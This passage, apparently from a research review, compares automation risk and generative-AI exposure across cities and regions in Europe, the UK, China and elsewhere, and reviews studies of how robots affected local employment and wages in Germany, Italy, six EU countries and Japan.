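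The OECD later switched to a score based on a survey of AI experts, who rated how well the technology available at the end of 2021 could replicate each skill and ability. An occupation counts as high-risk if more than a quarter of its skills and abilities are highly automatable. The OECD's *AI and automation are shifting skills and deepening regional labour shortages* applies this score to European workers in 2022. About 4% of city workers were in high-risk occupations, compared with 7.5% in towns and suburbs and 9% in rural areas. The gap between rural areas and cities was more than 10 percentage points in Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia, but less than 2 points in Luxembourg and the United Kingdom. The OECD attributes most of these differences to education.

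Automation risk also varies by industry. In the European data, a third of manufacturing jobs are at high risk, about five times the share in the next most exposed industry, according to the OECD's *Beyond automation* (2024). Manufacturing, trade and construction together account for almost 90% of high-risk jobs. Capital regions usually have little manufacturing, and in 22 of 28 countries the capital region has the lowest share of jobs at risk. The exceptions are Australia, Canada, Colombia, Mexico, Portugal and Spain.

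Crowley, Doran and McCann (2021) tested the role of density directly. They applied Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities to the 2018 Labour Force Survey in 24 European countries. They mostly used NUTS-2 regions, which are EU statistical regions that typically have 800,000 to 3 million people. On average, about 30% of a region's jobs had a probability of automation above 0.7. Norway had the lowest risk and Romania the highest.

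Crowley and colleagues found that denser regions had a lower share of jobs at risk, even compared with regions of similar education, income and broad occupational mix. The risk figures come entirely from each region's occupations, so the remaining link with density presumably reflects differences in occupations within the broad groups. Concentration in a few industries made no difference by itself, which makes sense because a region that specializes in finance and one that specializes in car parts can be equally concentrated. Regions whose jobs were spread across unrelated industries had lower risk.

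These results support the idea that urban places are less exposed to older kinds of automation, but they do not show whether exposure varies with city size, because a NUTS-2 region may contain one large city, several small ones or hardly any.

### British cities and Irish towns

Centre for Cities' *Cities Outlook 2018* (2018) covers the 63 largest urban areas in the UK. It measures the share of jobs in occupations that the innovation charity Nesta forecast as very likely to shrink by 2030. Occupations can shrink for reasons other than automation, so this measure is broader than the others.

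On average, 20.2% of city jobs were in such occupations. The share was almost the same in London (16.1%, or 908,000 jobs) as in Worthing, a seaside town in the south of England (16.0%, or 8,400 jobs), although these figures imply that London had more than 100 times as many jobs in total.

City AM, a London newspaper, listed the ten cities at each end of the ranking. Oxford, Cambridge, Reading and Worthing were all less exposed than London, while Mansfield, Sunderland, Wakefield and Stoke were the most exposed. The share of jobs at risk ranged from 13% in Oxford and Cambridge to nearly 30% in Mansfield. None of the largest cities, such as Birmingham, Manchester or Glasgow, was among the ten most exposed. Small British cities thus vary more in exposure than large ones, just as small US metros vary more in robot density.

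In Britain, exposure varies more clearly by region than by city size. About 18% of jobs were at risk in southern cities and 23% in cities elsewhere, according to HR Magazine's *North and Midlands most exposed to automation-related job losses*. Many northern and Midland cities once depended on heavy industry, but their exposure no longer comes mainly from factories. They largely replaced the lost industrial jobs with routine work in call centers, shops and warehouses, according to Prospect's *Automation is set to worsen the north-south divide*. In the US forecasts, by contrast, Kokomo and Elkhart rank high because they still have so many factory jobs.

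Some rankings also depend on which score is used. The Nesta forecast placed Blackpool, a seaside resort, among Britain's ten safest cities, whereas Frey and Osborne's probabilities made the resort of Myrtle Beach the second most exposed US city. The difference may arise because the Nesta forecast gave better prospects to hotel and restaurant work.

Neighboring places can differ just as much. Crowley and Doran (2019), in *Automation and Irish Towns*, estimated that two in five Irish jobs were at high risk. Many high-risk towns were close to low-risk ones, so a regional average would have hidden much of the variation. Because people can commute between neighboring towns, a town's own jobs may be a poor guide to its residents' prospects.

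### Two kinds of Chinese city

*Automation Impacts on China's Polarized Job Market* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) repeated the US calculation for China. Morgan Frank, who led the US study, was a co-author. The paper combined Frey and Osborne's probabilities with the 2010 census, which divides Chinese workers into 413 occupations. The census covered 295 cities, but only 102 city governments had released the detailed figures, so the sample may not be typical of the country.

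Across 102 Chinese cities, the average probability of automation ranges from 63.8% in Beijing to 83.7% in Zhumadian, with a simple average of 76%. More than 70 of these cities are at least as exposed as the most exposed US city. Many Chinese people worked in farming and manufacturing in 2010, and Frey and Osborne gave both high probabilities of automation.

Across all 102 cities, size had no overall relationship with exposure (p = 0.86, so a pattern this weak could easily be chance). Chen and colleagues then separated 20 "premium" cities, which had more top universities and high-speed trains, from the other 82. Exposure fell with size among the premium cities, even more steeply than in the US, and rose with size among the others. They use four cities to illustrate how the two trends can cancel out.

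| | Small city | Large city |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | Putian, 77.5% | Beijing, 63.8% |
| Other | Sanya, 70.7% | Nanyang, 83.3% |
| Average | 74.1% | 73.6% |

A Chinese "city" in these data includes the surrounding countryside, so a large population can mean many farmers. Commuting ties limit how much countryside a US metro includes. Nanyang is one of China's most populous cities, but 79% of its workers are in farming and related industries. Putian is known for making shoes and Sanya for tourism. In the 82 cities other than these three, the number of farming, factory and construction workers grows faster than city size.

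The opposite trends come partly from how the study sorted the cities. Large cities with many universities and trains tend to be service centers, which have low exposure, so sorting by universities and trains removes most of the large service centers from the other group. The largest cities left in that group are mainly farming, mining and manufacturing areas. Chen and colleagues also sorted cities by administrative rank, which the government set between the 1950s and the 1990s, and again found opposite trends. This is better evidence because rank is less likely to result from a city's present industries. In their table, exposure averages about 71% in the high-ranking cities and 77% in the rest.

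Chen and colleagues attribute the division to central planning, which concentrated universities, railways and services in some cities and encouraged others to specialize. They had no access to the historical plans, so they inferred this from where the government invested.

Their results also complicate the US explanation that specialization makes large cities safer. Cities whose workers were spread more evenly across occupations had lower exposure in China but higher exposure in the US. The kind of specialization may explain the difference. An uneven spread in China often means a very large number of farmers, while in a large US city it may mean many software developers and lawyers.

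### Generative AI in OECD regions

To estimate exposure to generative AI, the OECD adapted the ratings that Brookings used for US metros, which researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere produced in 2023. A worker is "exposed" if a language model could speed up at least 20% of the tasks in the worker's occupation, and "highly exposed" if the share is at least 50%. The estimates cover 36 countries. One version counts only what a language model could do by itself, and the other adds tasks that would need further software.

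With a language model alone, 32% of urban workers and 21% of other workers are exposed. In the European Union, the shares are 36% in cities and 21% in rural areas. These gaps are much wider than the 5-point gap Brookings found between urban and rural US counties, partly because of the use of a threshold.

Suppose half of a city's workers are in occupations where AI could speed up 25% of tasks, and the other half are in occupations where it could speed up 15%. In a rural area, the split is 20% and 80%. Average exposure is 20% in the city and 17% in the rural area, a ratio of less than 1.2 to 1. But 50% of the city's workers are in occupations above the 20% threshold, compared with 20% of rural workers, a ratio of 2.5 to 1.

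When the OECD includes tasks that need additional software, the share of highly exposed workers ranges from 16% in Guerrero, Mexico, to 77% in Greater London. Prague and Zurich are also among the more exposed regions. In Colombia, Bogotá's share is more than three times that of La Guajira, a largely rural region on the Caribbean coast.

The share of city workers who are highly exposed is fairly similar across EU countries, from 53% in Romania to 64% in Sweden, excluding Luxembourg and Spain. The rural share varies more, by 31 points, and is highest in the Netherlands and lowest in Romania. As a result, the gap between cities and rural areas is about 8 points in Belgium but close to 35 in Romania. The gap depends mostly on the jobs rural people do. Only 7% of EU farm workers would be highly exposed, compared with almost 90% of workers in information and communications and 97% in finance and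 insurance.

Regions with high automation risk tend to have low exposure to generative AI, and vice versa. This is the same reversal as in the US, and the OECD finds it statistically significant. Some places, including Sicily and Andalusia, are low on both, as is McAllen, Texas.

### AI patents and a missing reversal

The reversal is less general with Webb's older score, which he built by comparing job descriptions with AI patents. In *The Geography of New Technology*, Cnossen and Koster (2024) applied his scores for AI, software and robots to 2016 employment in 227 European regions. They ranked occupations by percentile and averaged the percentiles across each region's workers.

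| Group of regions | Number | Correlation between AI and robot scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nordic | 24 | -0.64 |
| Western Europe | 92 | -0.53 |
| Eastern Europe | 60 | 0.77 |
| Southern Europe | 51 | 0.82 |

In northern and western Europe, regions more exposed to robots are usually less exposed to AI, while in eastern and southern Europe the same regions are exposed to both. Farming probably explains much of this difference, because Webb's AI score is highest for farm work, and farming employs more people in countries such as Romania and Greece. Manufacturing is another likely reason, since it raises a region's score for all three technologies.

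Cnossen and Koster also estimated the effect of density among regions with similar industries, education and income in the same country. A tenfold increase in density corresponds to an AI score about 3.2 percentile points higher, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points. The increase is about 4 points in southern and eastern Europe and 1.6 points in the north and west, where it is not clearly different from zero. Robot exposure falls by about 1.5 points, which is also not clearly different from zero.

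Regional AI scores range from 28 to 95, so density makes a small difference when these other characteristics are held constant. Moving a tenth of a region's jobs from manufacturing to services such as shops and hotels would lower its AI score by about 6.7 points, twice the effect of a tenfold change in density.

### Differences within Beijing

A single score for a city can hide differences between its districts. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mapped exposure by neighborhood in *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, using about 5 million job postings from 2018 to 2024. They had five AI models rate the exposure of 1,605 standard Chinese occupations and averaged the ratings. A matching program then assigned each posting to an occupation. Experts checked 500 of the matches and judged more than 93% correct.

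Exposure in Beijing was highest in three central districts, Financial Street, the Guomao business district, and the technology center Zhongguancun, where scores were consistently above 0.3. It was low on the outskirts, where more of the jobs were in factories and low-skill services. Between 2023 and 2024, exposure rose markedly in a secondary center that the city government is developing, but it remained low in the outer suburbs.

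The map shows where employers advertise jobs, not where exposed workers live. A programmer who commutes from the outskirts to Zhongguancun counts toward the center. If some companies advertise all their vacancies under their head office's address, the map also overstates how concentrated the exposed jobs are.

Beijing has the lowest automation risk of the 102 cities that Chen and colleagues studied. San Jose also has low automation risk, along with high AI exposure. But He and colleagues scored AI exposure only for Beijing, so their results cannot show whether AI exposure rises with city size in China.

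### The patterns by country

The table lists the findings by country. The British and Irish automation figures and all the Chinese figures come from the national studies. The European rankings are from Crowley and colleagues, and most of the other figures are from the OECD. "Highly exposed" includes tasks that need additional software.

| Country | Places compared | Automation risk | AI exposure |
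|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Metros | Higher in small metros | Higher in large metros |
| United Kingdom | 63 cities; large regions | 16% in London, from 13% to nearly 30% in smaller cities | 77% highly exposed in Greater London |
| Ireland | Towns | High-risk towns often near low-risk ones | - |
| Norway | Regions | Lowest of 24 European countries; regions about 2 points apart | - |
| Romania | Regions; cities and rural areas | Highest of 24 European countries; regions up to 19 points apart | Cities about 35 points above rural areas |
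| Hungary | Cities and rural areas | Rural areas more than 10 points above cities | Cities at least twice as exposed as rural areas |
| Czechia | Regions; cities and rural areas | Rural areas more than 10 points above cities | Prague among the more exposed regions |
| Luxembourg | Cities and rural areas | Gap of less than 2 points | 84% highly exposed in cities, the highest in the EU |
| Colombia | Regions | Highest in La Guajira (29%), but not lowest in the capital | Bogotá more than three times La Guajira |
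| Canada | Provinces | Not lowest in the capital's province | - |
| China | 102 cities; Beijing neighborhoods | No overall relationship with size | Higher in central Beijing than on the outskirts |

The two US patterns therefore hold fairly widely between urban and rural areas. There is much less evidence that they hold between small and large cities, and China is a clear exception to the automation pattern.

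### Why the figures are hard to compare

Estimates of risk depend heavily on the measure used. About 16% of London's jobs were in occupations that Centre for Cities counted as very likely to shrink, but the OECD puts less than 1% of Greater London's jobs at high risk of automation. One country's figure from the first measure can't meaningfully be compared with another's from the second, and comparisons between places are safer when a single study scored all of them.

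Most of the scores describe US work, because the OECD's measures, Frey and Osborne's probabilities and Webb's scores all use O\*NET. If jobs in poorer places generally involve more routine manual work than the US descriptions imply, the scores understate automation risk there and overstate how much work a language model could speed up. Chen and colleagues could not correct for this because China has no comparable statistics on the tasks within each occupation.

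Converting the scores to foreign job categories also loses detail. Crowley and colleagues had to combine 702 US occupations into 122 European ones, which reduced the standard deviation of the automation probabilities from 0.36 to 0.27. If a US occupation with a probability of 0.9 is combined with one at 0.4, the average is 0.65, and nobody in the combined occupation counts as being at high risk, even in a region where nearly all of them do the more automatable job.

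Three students matched Chinese occupations to US ones by title and description. They found no match for leaders of government bodies and state-owned companies, so Chen and colleagues gave those jobs an automation probability of zero. This slightly lowers the scores of administrative centers, though such leaders are probably too few to explain the low figures for Beijing and Shanghai.

Regions are often poor substitutes for labor markets. In the OECD figures, the most exposed US region has between seven and eight times the automation risk of the least exposed, but the ratio falls to 2.3 without the District of Columbia. The District is the center of a metro, while every other US region in the comparison is an entire state. A region can also be larger than a labor market. Ottawa, for example, shares Ontario with much of Canada's car industry, so the city could have a low risk even though the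 province does not.

The main industries of small cities differ between countries. Many small US metros with high automation risk are manufacturing centers, while their British counterparts often have call centers and warehouses, and a small Chinese city may be a beach resort. Agriculture is especially important because it is highly exposed according to Frey and Osborne's probabilities and Webb's AI score, but not according to the generative AI ratings. In a country where small places depend mainly on farming, the relationship between city size and exposure will therefore reverse strongly between automation and generative AI, but weakly or not at all between robots and Webb's AI.

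A better test would define cities by commuting patterns in every country and estimate the size gradient separately for each country. The OECD and the European Union already define such areas, each made up of a city and its commuting zone. Researchers could then check whether the gradient remains among cities with similar shares of farming, manufacturing and government jobs.

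## What robots and AI did to local jobs in other countries

The US finding that robots lowered local employment and wages holds only partly elsewhere. In Germany, places with more robots seem to have lost factory jobs but gained about as many in services. A study of six European countries found job losses about half as large as in the US, while a study of Japan found that cheaper robots raised employment. The estimates for Italy are too imprecise to show whether the US finding holds there. For AI, a study of European regions found faster job growth where more workers were exposed to it, but its data end in 2018.

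### Germany: fewer factory jobs, more service jobs

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) repeated Acemoglu and Restrepo's US shift-share analysis for 402 German counties from 1994 to 2014, using robot adoption in seven other European countries as the instrument. It controlled for workers' age and education, trade with China and Eastern Europe, and investment in computers and communications equipment. It left out the US study's adjustment for industry growth, which had made little difference to the US results.

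The average German county added an estimated 4.6 robots per thousand workers. The most exposed were Wolfsburg, Dingolfing-Landau and Ingolstadt, where Volkswagen, BMW and Audi have large plants.

| Change in local jobs for each additional robot | United States, 1990-2007 | Germany, 1994-2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | about -2 | -1.7 |
| All other industries | about -4 | +2.0 |
| Total | about -6 | +0.3 |

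The US column divides the six lost jobs between manufacturing and other sectors in the same proportions as Acemoglu and Restrepo's employment estimates. By these figures, each robot removed nearly as many factory jobs in Germany as in the US, although Dauth and colleagues describe German displacement as about half as large. The two countries differ more outside manufacturing, where the US lost jobs and Germany gained them. *German Robots*, an earlier version of the German study, estimated a loss of two manufacturing jobs per robot.

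The estimate of robots' effect on total employment in Germany is more certain than the separate estimates for manufacturing and other industries. With margins of error designed for shift-share studies, the total effect lies between a loss of about 2 jobs per robot and a gain of about 2.5, which rules out a loss of six. The effects on manufacturing (give or take about 2 jobs) and on other industries (give or take about 3) could each be zero, though a more conventional calculation shows a clear drop in factory employment. Dauth and colleagues conclude that new service jobs "fully offset" the lost factory jobs, which is plausible, but the estimates are too uncertain to support such a firm conclusion.

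Almost 90% of the growth outside manufacturing was in business services, such as information technology, cleaning and security. Construction, consumer services and public employment hardly changed. In the US, by contrast, robots reduced work in construction, retail and personal services.

Dauth and colleagues raise the possibility that some of the growth in German service jobs is outsourcing. If a car maker dismisses its 50 cleaners and hires a contractor with 50 cleaners, the data show 50 fewer factory jobs and 50 more service jobs, even though the same work is being done. Outsourcing could therefore exaggerate both the loss of factory jobs and the gain in service jobs without affecting total employment.

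Local wages changed little. One more robot per thousand workers lowered them by 0.04%, compared with 0.77% in the US. The 0.04% drop is not clearly different from zero. Wages seem to have fallen slightly in manufacturing and risen slightly in services.

### Existing and new workers in Germany

People who already worked in a German factory were more likely to stay at the same plant if their county was more exposed to robots. About three-quarters of this effect came from workers who changed occupation within the plant, usually to less routine, better-paid work.

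Dauth and colleagues also followed 720,000 manufacturing workers for 20 years, comparing those in industries at the 75th percentile of robot growth with similar workers in industries at the 25th. Workers in the more exposed industries spent 171 more days at their original plant but only about 30 more days in employment overall, because they spent less time at other employers. Their total earnings over the 20 years were lower by about 9% of one year's pay, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

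Some workers lost more than that average. Machine operators in the more exposed industries lost about 41% of a year's pay over the 20 years, while college graduates gained. Workers who had to leave their original plant also did worse than those who stayed.

Much of the shift from factories to services happened because new workers found fewer factory openings and took service jobs, rather than because of layoffs. People who started work after 1994 account for about half of the drop in factory employment and more than three-quarters of the growth in other industries. Young workers in exposed counties also became more likely to have a university degree and less likely to have completed an apprenticeship. Dauth and colleagues think robots may have left young people better off in the long run.

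Exposed German counties also attracted service workers from other regions, whereas Faber and colleagues found that robots reduced migration into exposed US zones. The migration into German counties makes their job gains harder to interpret, because some of the people who filled the new jobs would otherwise have worked in the comparison counties.

### Italy: a wide margin of error

In *Robots and employment*, Dottori (2020) applied the same approach to 1991–2016 data from 784 Italian labor markets, which resemble US commuting zones. He found no clear effect on total employment and concluded that Italy's experience was closer to Germany's than to that of the US.

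The local estimates are too imprecise to support that conclusion. In Dottori's preferred version, one more robot per thousand workers raised employment by 0.02%, with a margin of error of about 1.35 percentage points. This corresponds to anything from a loss of 13 jobs per robot to a gain of 14, which includes both the German and the US estimates. Manufacturing employment fell by 2.2%, but this estimate is not statistically significant either, and it changes sign when Dottori measures manufacturing jobs as a share of the working-age population.

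Dottori's evidence on individual workers better supports the comparison with Germany. Over 23 years, manufacturing workers in industries at the 75th percentile of robot growth worked 93 more days than similar workers in industries at the 25th, or about four more days a year, because they stayed longer with their original employer. New workers were less likely to enter the industries that added robots. Manufacturing's share of new workers fell from 24% to 16% between 1993 and 2016, and Dottori estimates that robots account for about a fifth of the drop.

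### Six European countries together

*The impact of industrial robots on EU employment and wages* (Chiacchio, Petropoulos and Pichler, 2018) compared 116 regions of Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden from 1995 to 2007. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment rate by 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points, about half the US effect. Since about 48% of people over 15 in these regions had jobs, this is a loss of three or four jobs per robot.

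Job losses were largest among young people, and clearer among men and workers with a secondary education than among other groups. One version of the analysis shows hourly wages falling by about 0.6% for each additional robot per thousand workers, but most versions show no clear effect on wages.

The regions added an average of 3.3 robots per thousand workers, which implies an employment rate 0.5 to 0.65 percentage points lower than it would have been without them. The rate rose by 4.6 points over the period, so other changes in these economies had a much larger effect.

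These losses are hard to reconcile with the results for Germany, which has more robots than any other European country. The data may explain part of the difference. Chiacchio and colleagues had only a national employment rate for Germany in 1995, so they estimated the regional rates from the 1999 pattern. Their regions are also much larger than the German counties, and comparing regions in different countries makes it harder to separate the effects of robots from those of national policies and booms.

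Chiacchio and colleagues also found no clear drop in manufacturing employment, where one would expect losses. Among the service industries they tested, only wholesale and retail had a clear loss. They did find fewer jobs for machine operators and more for technicians, which fits the idea that robots replaced factory labor. But the effect was no longer clear when they measured employment growth instead of the change in the employment rate. Their result is weaker evidence than that of the German study, which used social security records for nearly all private employees.

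Estimates for individual French firms also conflict. Dottori cites a study by Acemoglu and co-authors in which firms that adopted robots added jobs but their competitors lost more, and another by Aghion and co-authors that found a net gain. Neither result translates directly into an effect on a city, which depends on where the competitors are. If a plant that uses robots hires 50 people and takes business from a competitor that then lays off 80, the plant's city loses 30 jobs if the competitor is also there, but gains 50 if the competitor is in another region.

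### Japan: cheaper robots and more jobs

Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024), in *Robots and Employment*, based their estimates for 1978 to 2017 on robot prices. Price changes affected industries differently because industries use robots for different tasks. Car makers do a lot of welding, while makers of electrical machinery do more assembly, so when welding robots became cheaper relative to assembly robots, car makers had more reason to buy robots.

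Adachi and his co-authors used such differences to compare industries and, separately, commuting zones. In both comparisons, falling robot prices increased the number of robots and employment. In a 2022 manuscript, they attribute the job growth to robots raising productivity, which allowed the industries that adopted them to produce more.

ITIF (2021), a US think tank that studies technology policy, reports a 2020 draft's finding that when lower prices led an industry to use 1% more robots, its employment rose by 0.28%. At that rate, an industry with 100,000 workers and 2,000 robots would add 20 robots and 280 jobs, or 14 jobs per robot.

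This is not directly comparable with the US loss of six jobs per robot. A price cut saves a company money even on robots it would have bought at the old price, and those savings can help it expand before it buys any extra robots. An industry can also grow by hiring workers away from other industries, so a gain for the industry need not be a gain for the city or the country.

A method closer to the US one gave a less positive result. Adachi, Kainuma and colleagues (2019) compared Japanese regional labor markets using International Federation of Robotics data and found no clear relationship between robots and total employment, but manufacturing employment was higher where there were more robots. Across the Japanese results, robots did not reduce overall local employment, but the evidence that they increased it is less consistent.

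| Place | Period | Areas compared | All local jobs | Manufacturing jobs | Local wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1990-2007 | 722 commuting zones | Fell by about 6 per robot | Fell | Fell |
| Six EU countries | 1995-2007 | 116 regions | Fell by 3 or 4 per robot | No clear change | No consistent change |
| Germany | 1994-2014 | 402 counties | No clear change | Probably fell, by 1.7 per robot | No clear change |
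| Italy | 1991-2016 | 784 labor markets | No clear change, with a very wide margin | Inconsistent | - |
| Japan | 1978-2017 | Industries and commuting zones | Rose as robot prices fell | - | - |

### City size and local industry

None of the three European studies estimates the effect of robots separately for large and small cities. The Italian results allow the same indirect comparison as the US ones, because Dottori calculated them twice, once counting every area equally and once weighting areas by employment. The estimated effect of one more robot per thousand workers is a gain of 0.02% when areas count equally and a loss of 1.08% when they are weighted.

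Weighting made the losses smaller in the US and larger in Italy, though neither Italian estimate is clearly different from zero. When Dottori measures employment as a share of the working-age population, the weighted and unweighted estimates differ by only about 0.1 percentage points. The US and Italian results give no consistent sign that robots do more harm in small places.

*The local labour market impact of industrial robots* (Corsi, 2024), a doctoral thesis on Italy from 2009 to 2017, distinguishes urban from non-urban areas. Demand for skilled workers rose outside the cities as robots spread there, which could draw some of these workers away from urban areas. This finding concerns the kind of workers employers want, not whether a robot eliminates more jobs in urban or non-urban areas.

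Local industry seems to matter more, at least in Germany. Dauth and colleagues separated robots in the car industry from all others. One more robot per thousand workers lowered manufacturing employment by 0.44% for car-industry robots and 0.47% for the rest. Outside manufacturing, employment rose by 0.71% with car-industry robots but only 0.07% with others.

The estimates for service jobs are uncertain, but they suggest that new service jobs in Germany offset lost factory jobs mainly in car-making regions such as Wolfsburg. A town that made plastics or metal goods may have lost factory jobs without gaining service jobs. In the US, robots in the car industry and robots in other industries reduced total local employment by similar amounts.

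### AI exposure and jobs in European regions

Guarascio, Reljic and Stöllinger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, studied European regions from 2011 to 2018. They measured exposure to AI with a score by Edward Felten and co-authors, who surveyed roughly 2,000 people on whether ten uses of AI, such as image recognition and translation, were related to each of 52 human abilities. An occupation scores high if it depends heavily on abilities related to AI. The score does not show whether AI would replace workers or help them.

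Guarascio and colleagues found that employment grew faster in regions with a larger share of occupations exposed to AI, even after accounting for differences in manufacturing, research spending, output and company size. In some versions of the analysis, the relationship turned negative when they considered AI exposure and robots together. They caution that this part of their evidence does not establish cause.

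The two US studies of AI adoption, by Bonfiglioli and colleagues and by Huang, found the opposite, but the European score measures exposure rather than adoption.

Highly exposed regions may also have grown for unrelated reasons. Felten's score is highest for white-collar work, and demand for many professionals was rising anyway. Guarascio and colleagues tried to correct for this, but other causes of growth are hard to rule out when the study covers seven years in which most employers had not yet adopted AI. They also cite work by Albanesi and co-authors on 16 European countries, where more exposed occupations gained a larger share of employment between 2011 and 2019, especially occupations with many young or skilled workers. That agrees with the regional result but has the same limitation. Neither study provides much evidence about language models, which became widely used only later.

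### Why the results differ

**Differences in method** explain little of the gap between the German and US results. Dauth and colleagues tried ending their analysis in 2007, as the US study does, and still found no drop in total employment, while the estimated loss in manufacturing became smaller. They also combined the 402 counties into 258 and then 141 larger labor markets, with similar results. Controlling for investment in computers and communications equipment shifted the estimated effect on total employment from -0.08% to +0.07%, but both figures are close to zero. Method is a more likely explanation for the Japanese gains, because Adachi and colleagues measured the effect of cheaper robots.

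**Employment protection and unions** are the most directly tested explanation, but the results are inconclusive. Dauth and colleagues divided German counties by the share of workers who belonged to a union in 1993. One more robot per thousand workers lowered manufacturing employment by 0.26% in the more unionized half and by 0.75% in the less unionized half. The effect on workers staying at the same plant was twice as large in the more unionized half. Both differences are in the expected direction but well within the margin of error, and the two groups of counties may differ in other ways.

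Chiacchio and colleagues suggest that European employment laws softened the effect of robots, but they did not test this. They used the strictness of each country's laws to help predict robot adoption, which assumes that the laws affect jobs only through robots. This assumption is doubtful because rules on dismissal are meant to affect employment directly. To test their suggestion properly, they would need to check whether the same increase in robots did less harm where the laws were stricter.

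Job protection is a better explanation for German workers keeping their jobs than for the growth of business services. It may have helped other local employers indirectly, because workers who stay at a plant keep spending money in nearby shops. Dauth and colleagues note that robots did not cause mass layoffs in Germany, so any drop in local spending would have been limited.

Export demand could matter because a company with customers abroad can expand more when robots lower its costs. The gains in service jobs in German car regions fit this explanation, since cars are a major German export.

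Dauth and colleagues' estimates barely changed when they controlled for trade with China and Eastern Europe, so they probably did not mistake the effect of a trade boom for an effect of robots. Controlling for trade does not show whether robots helped German companies export more. Testing that would require comparing the effects of robots in industries that export a lot and industries that export little.

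Local robot makers may have added to employment in Japan. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, points out that Japan adopted robots unusually early and built them at home. A country that makes its own robots gains design and manufacturing jobs that an importing country does not. This explanation is reasonable, but neither the German nor the Italian study tests it. Germany also has robot makers, but the German study does not separate the regions where they are located from the rest.

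The age of the workforce could also affect the outcome, because a company with many workers near retirement can shrink without laying anyone off. Where workers are scarce, robots may fill jobs that would otherwise stay vacant. ITIF cites a postwar labor shortage as one reason for Japan's strong demand for robots.

The European studies provide only partial evidence on age. Dauth and colleagues controlled for the share of workers over 50 but did not check whether robots had a different effect in regions with older workforces. Dottori compared age groups among Italian factory workers and found that the oldest gained least from longer employment at their original company, perhaps because some retired early. Neither study shows whether an older workforce explains why Italy or Germany differs from the US.
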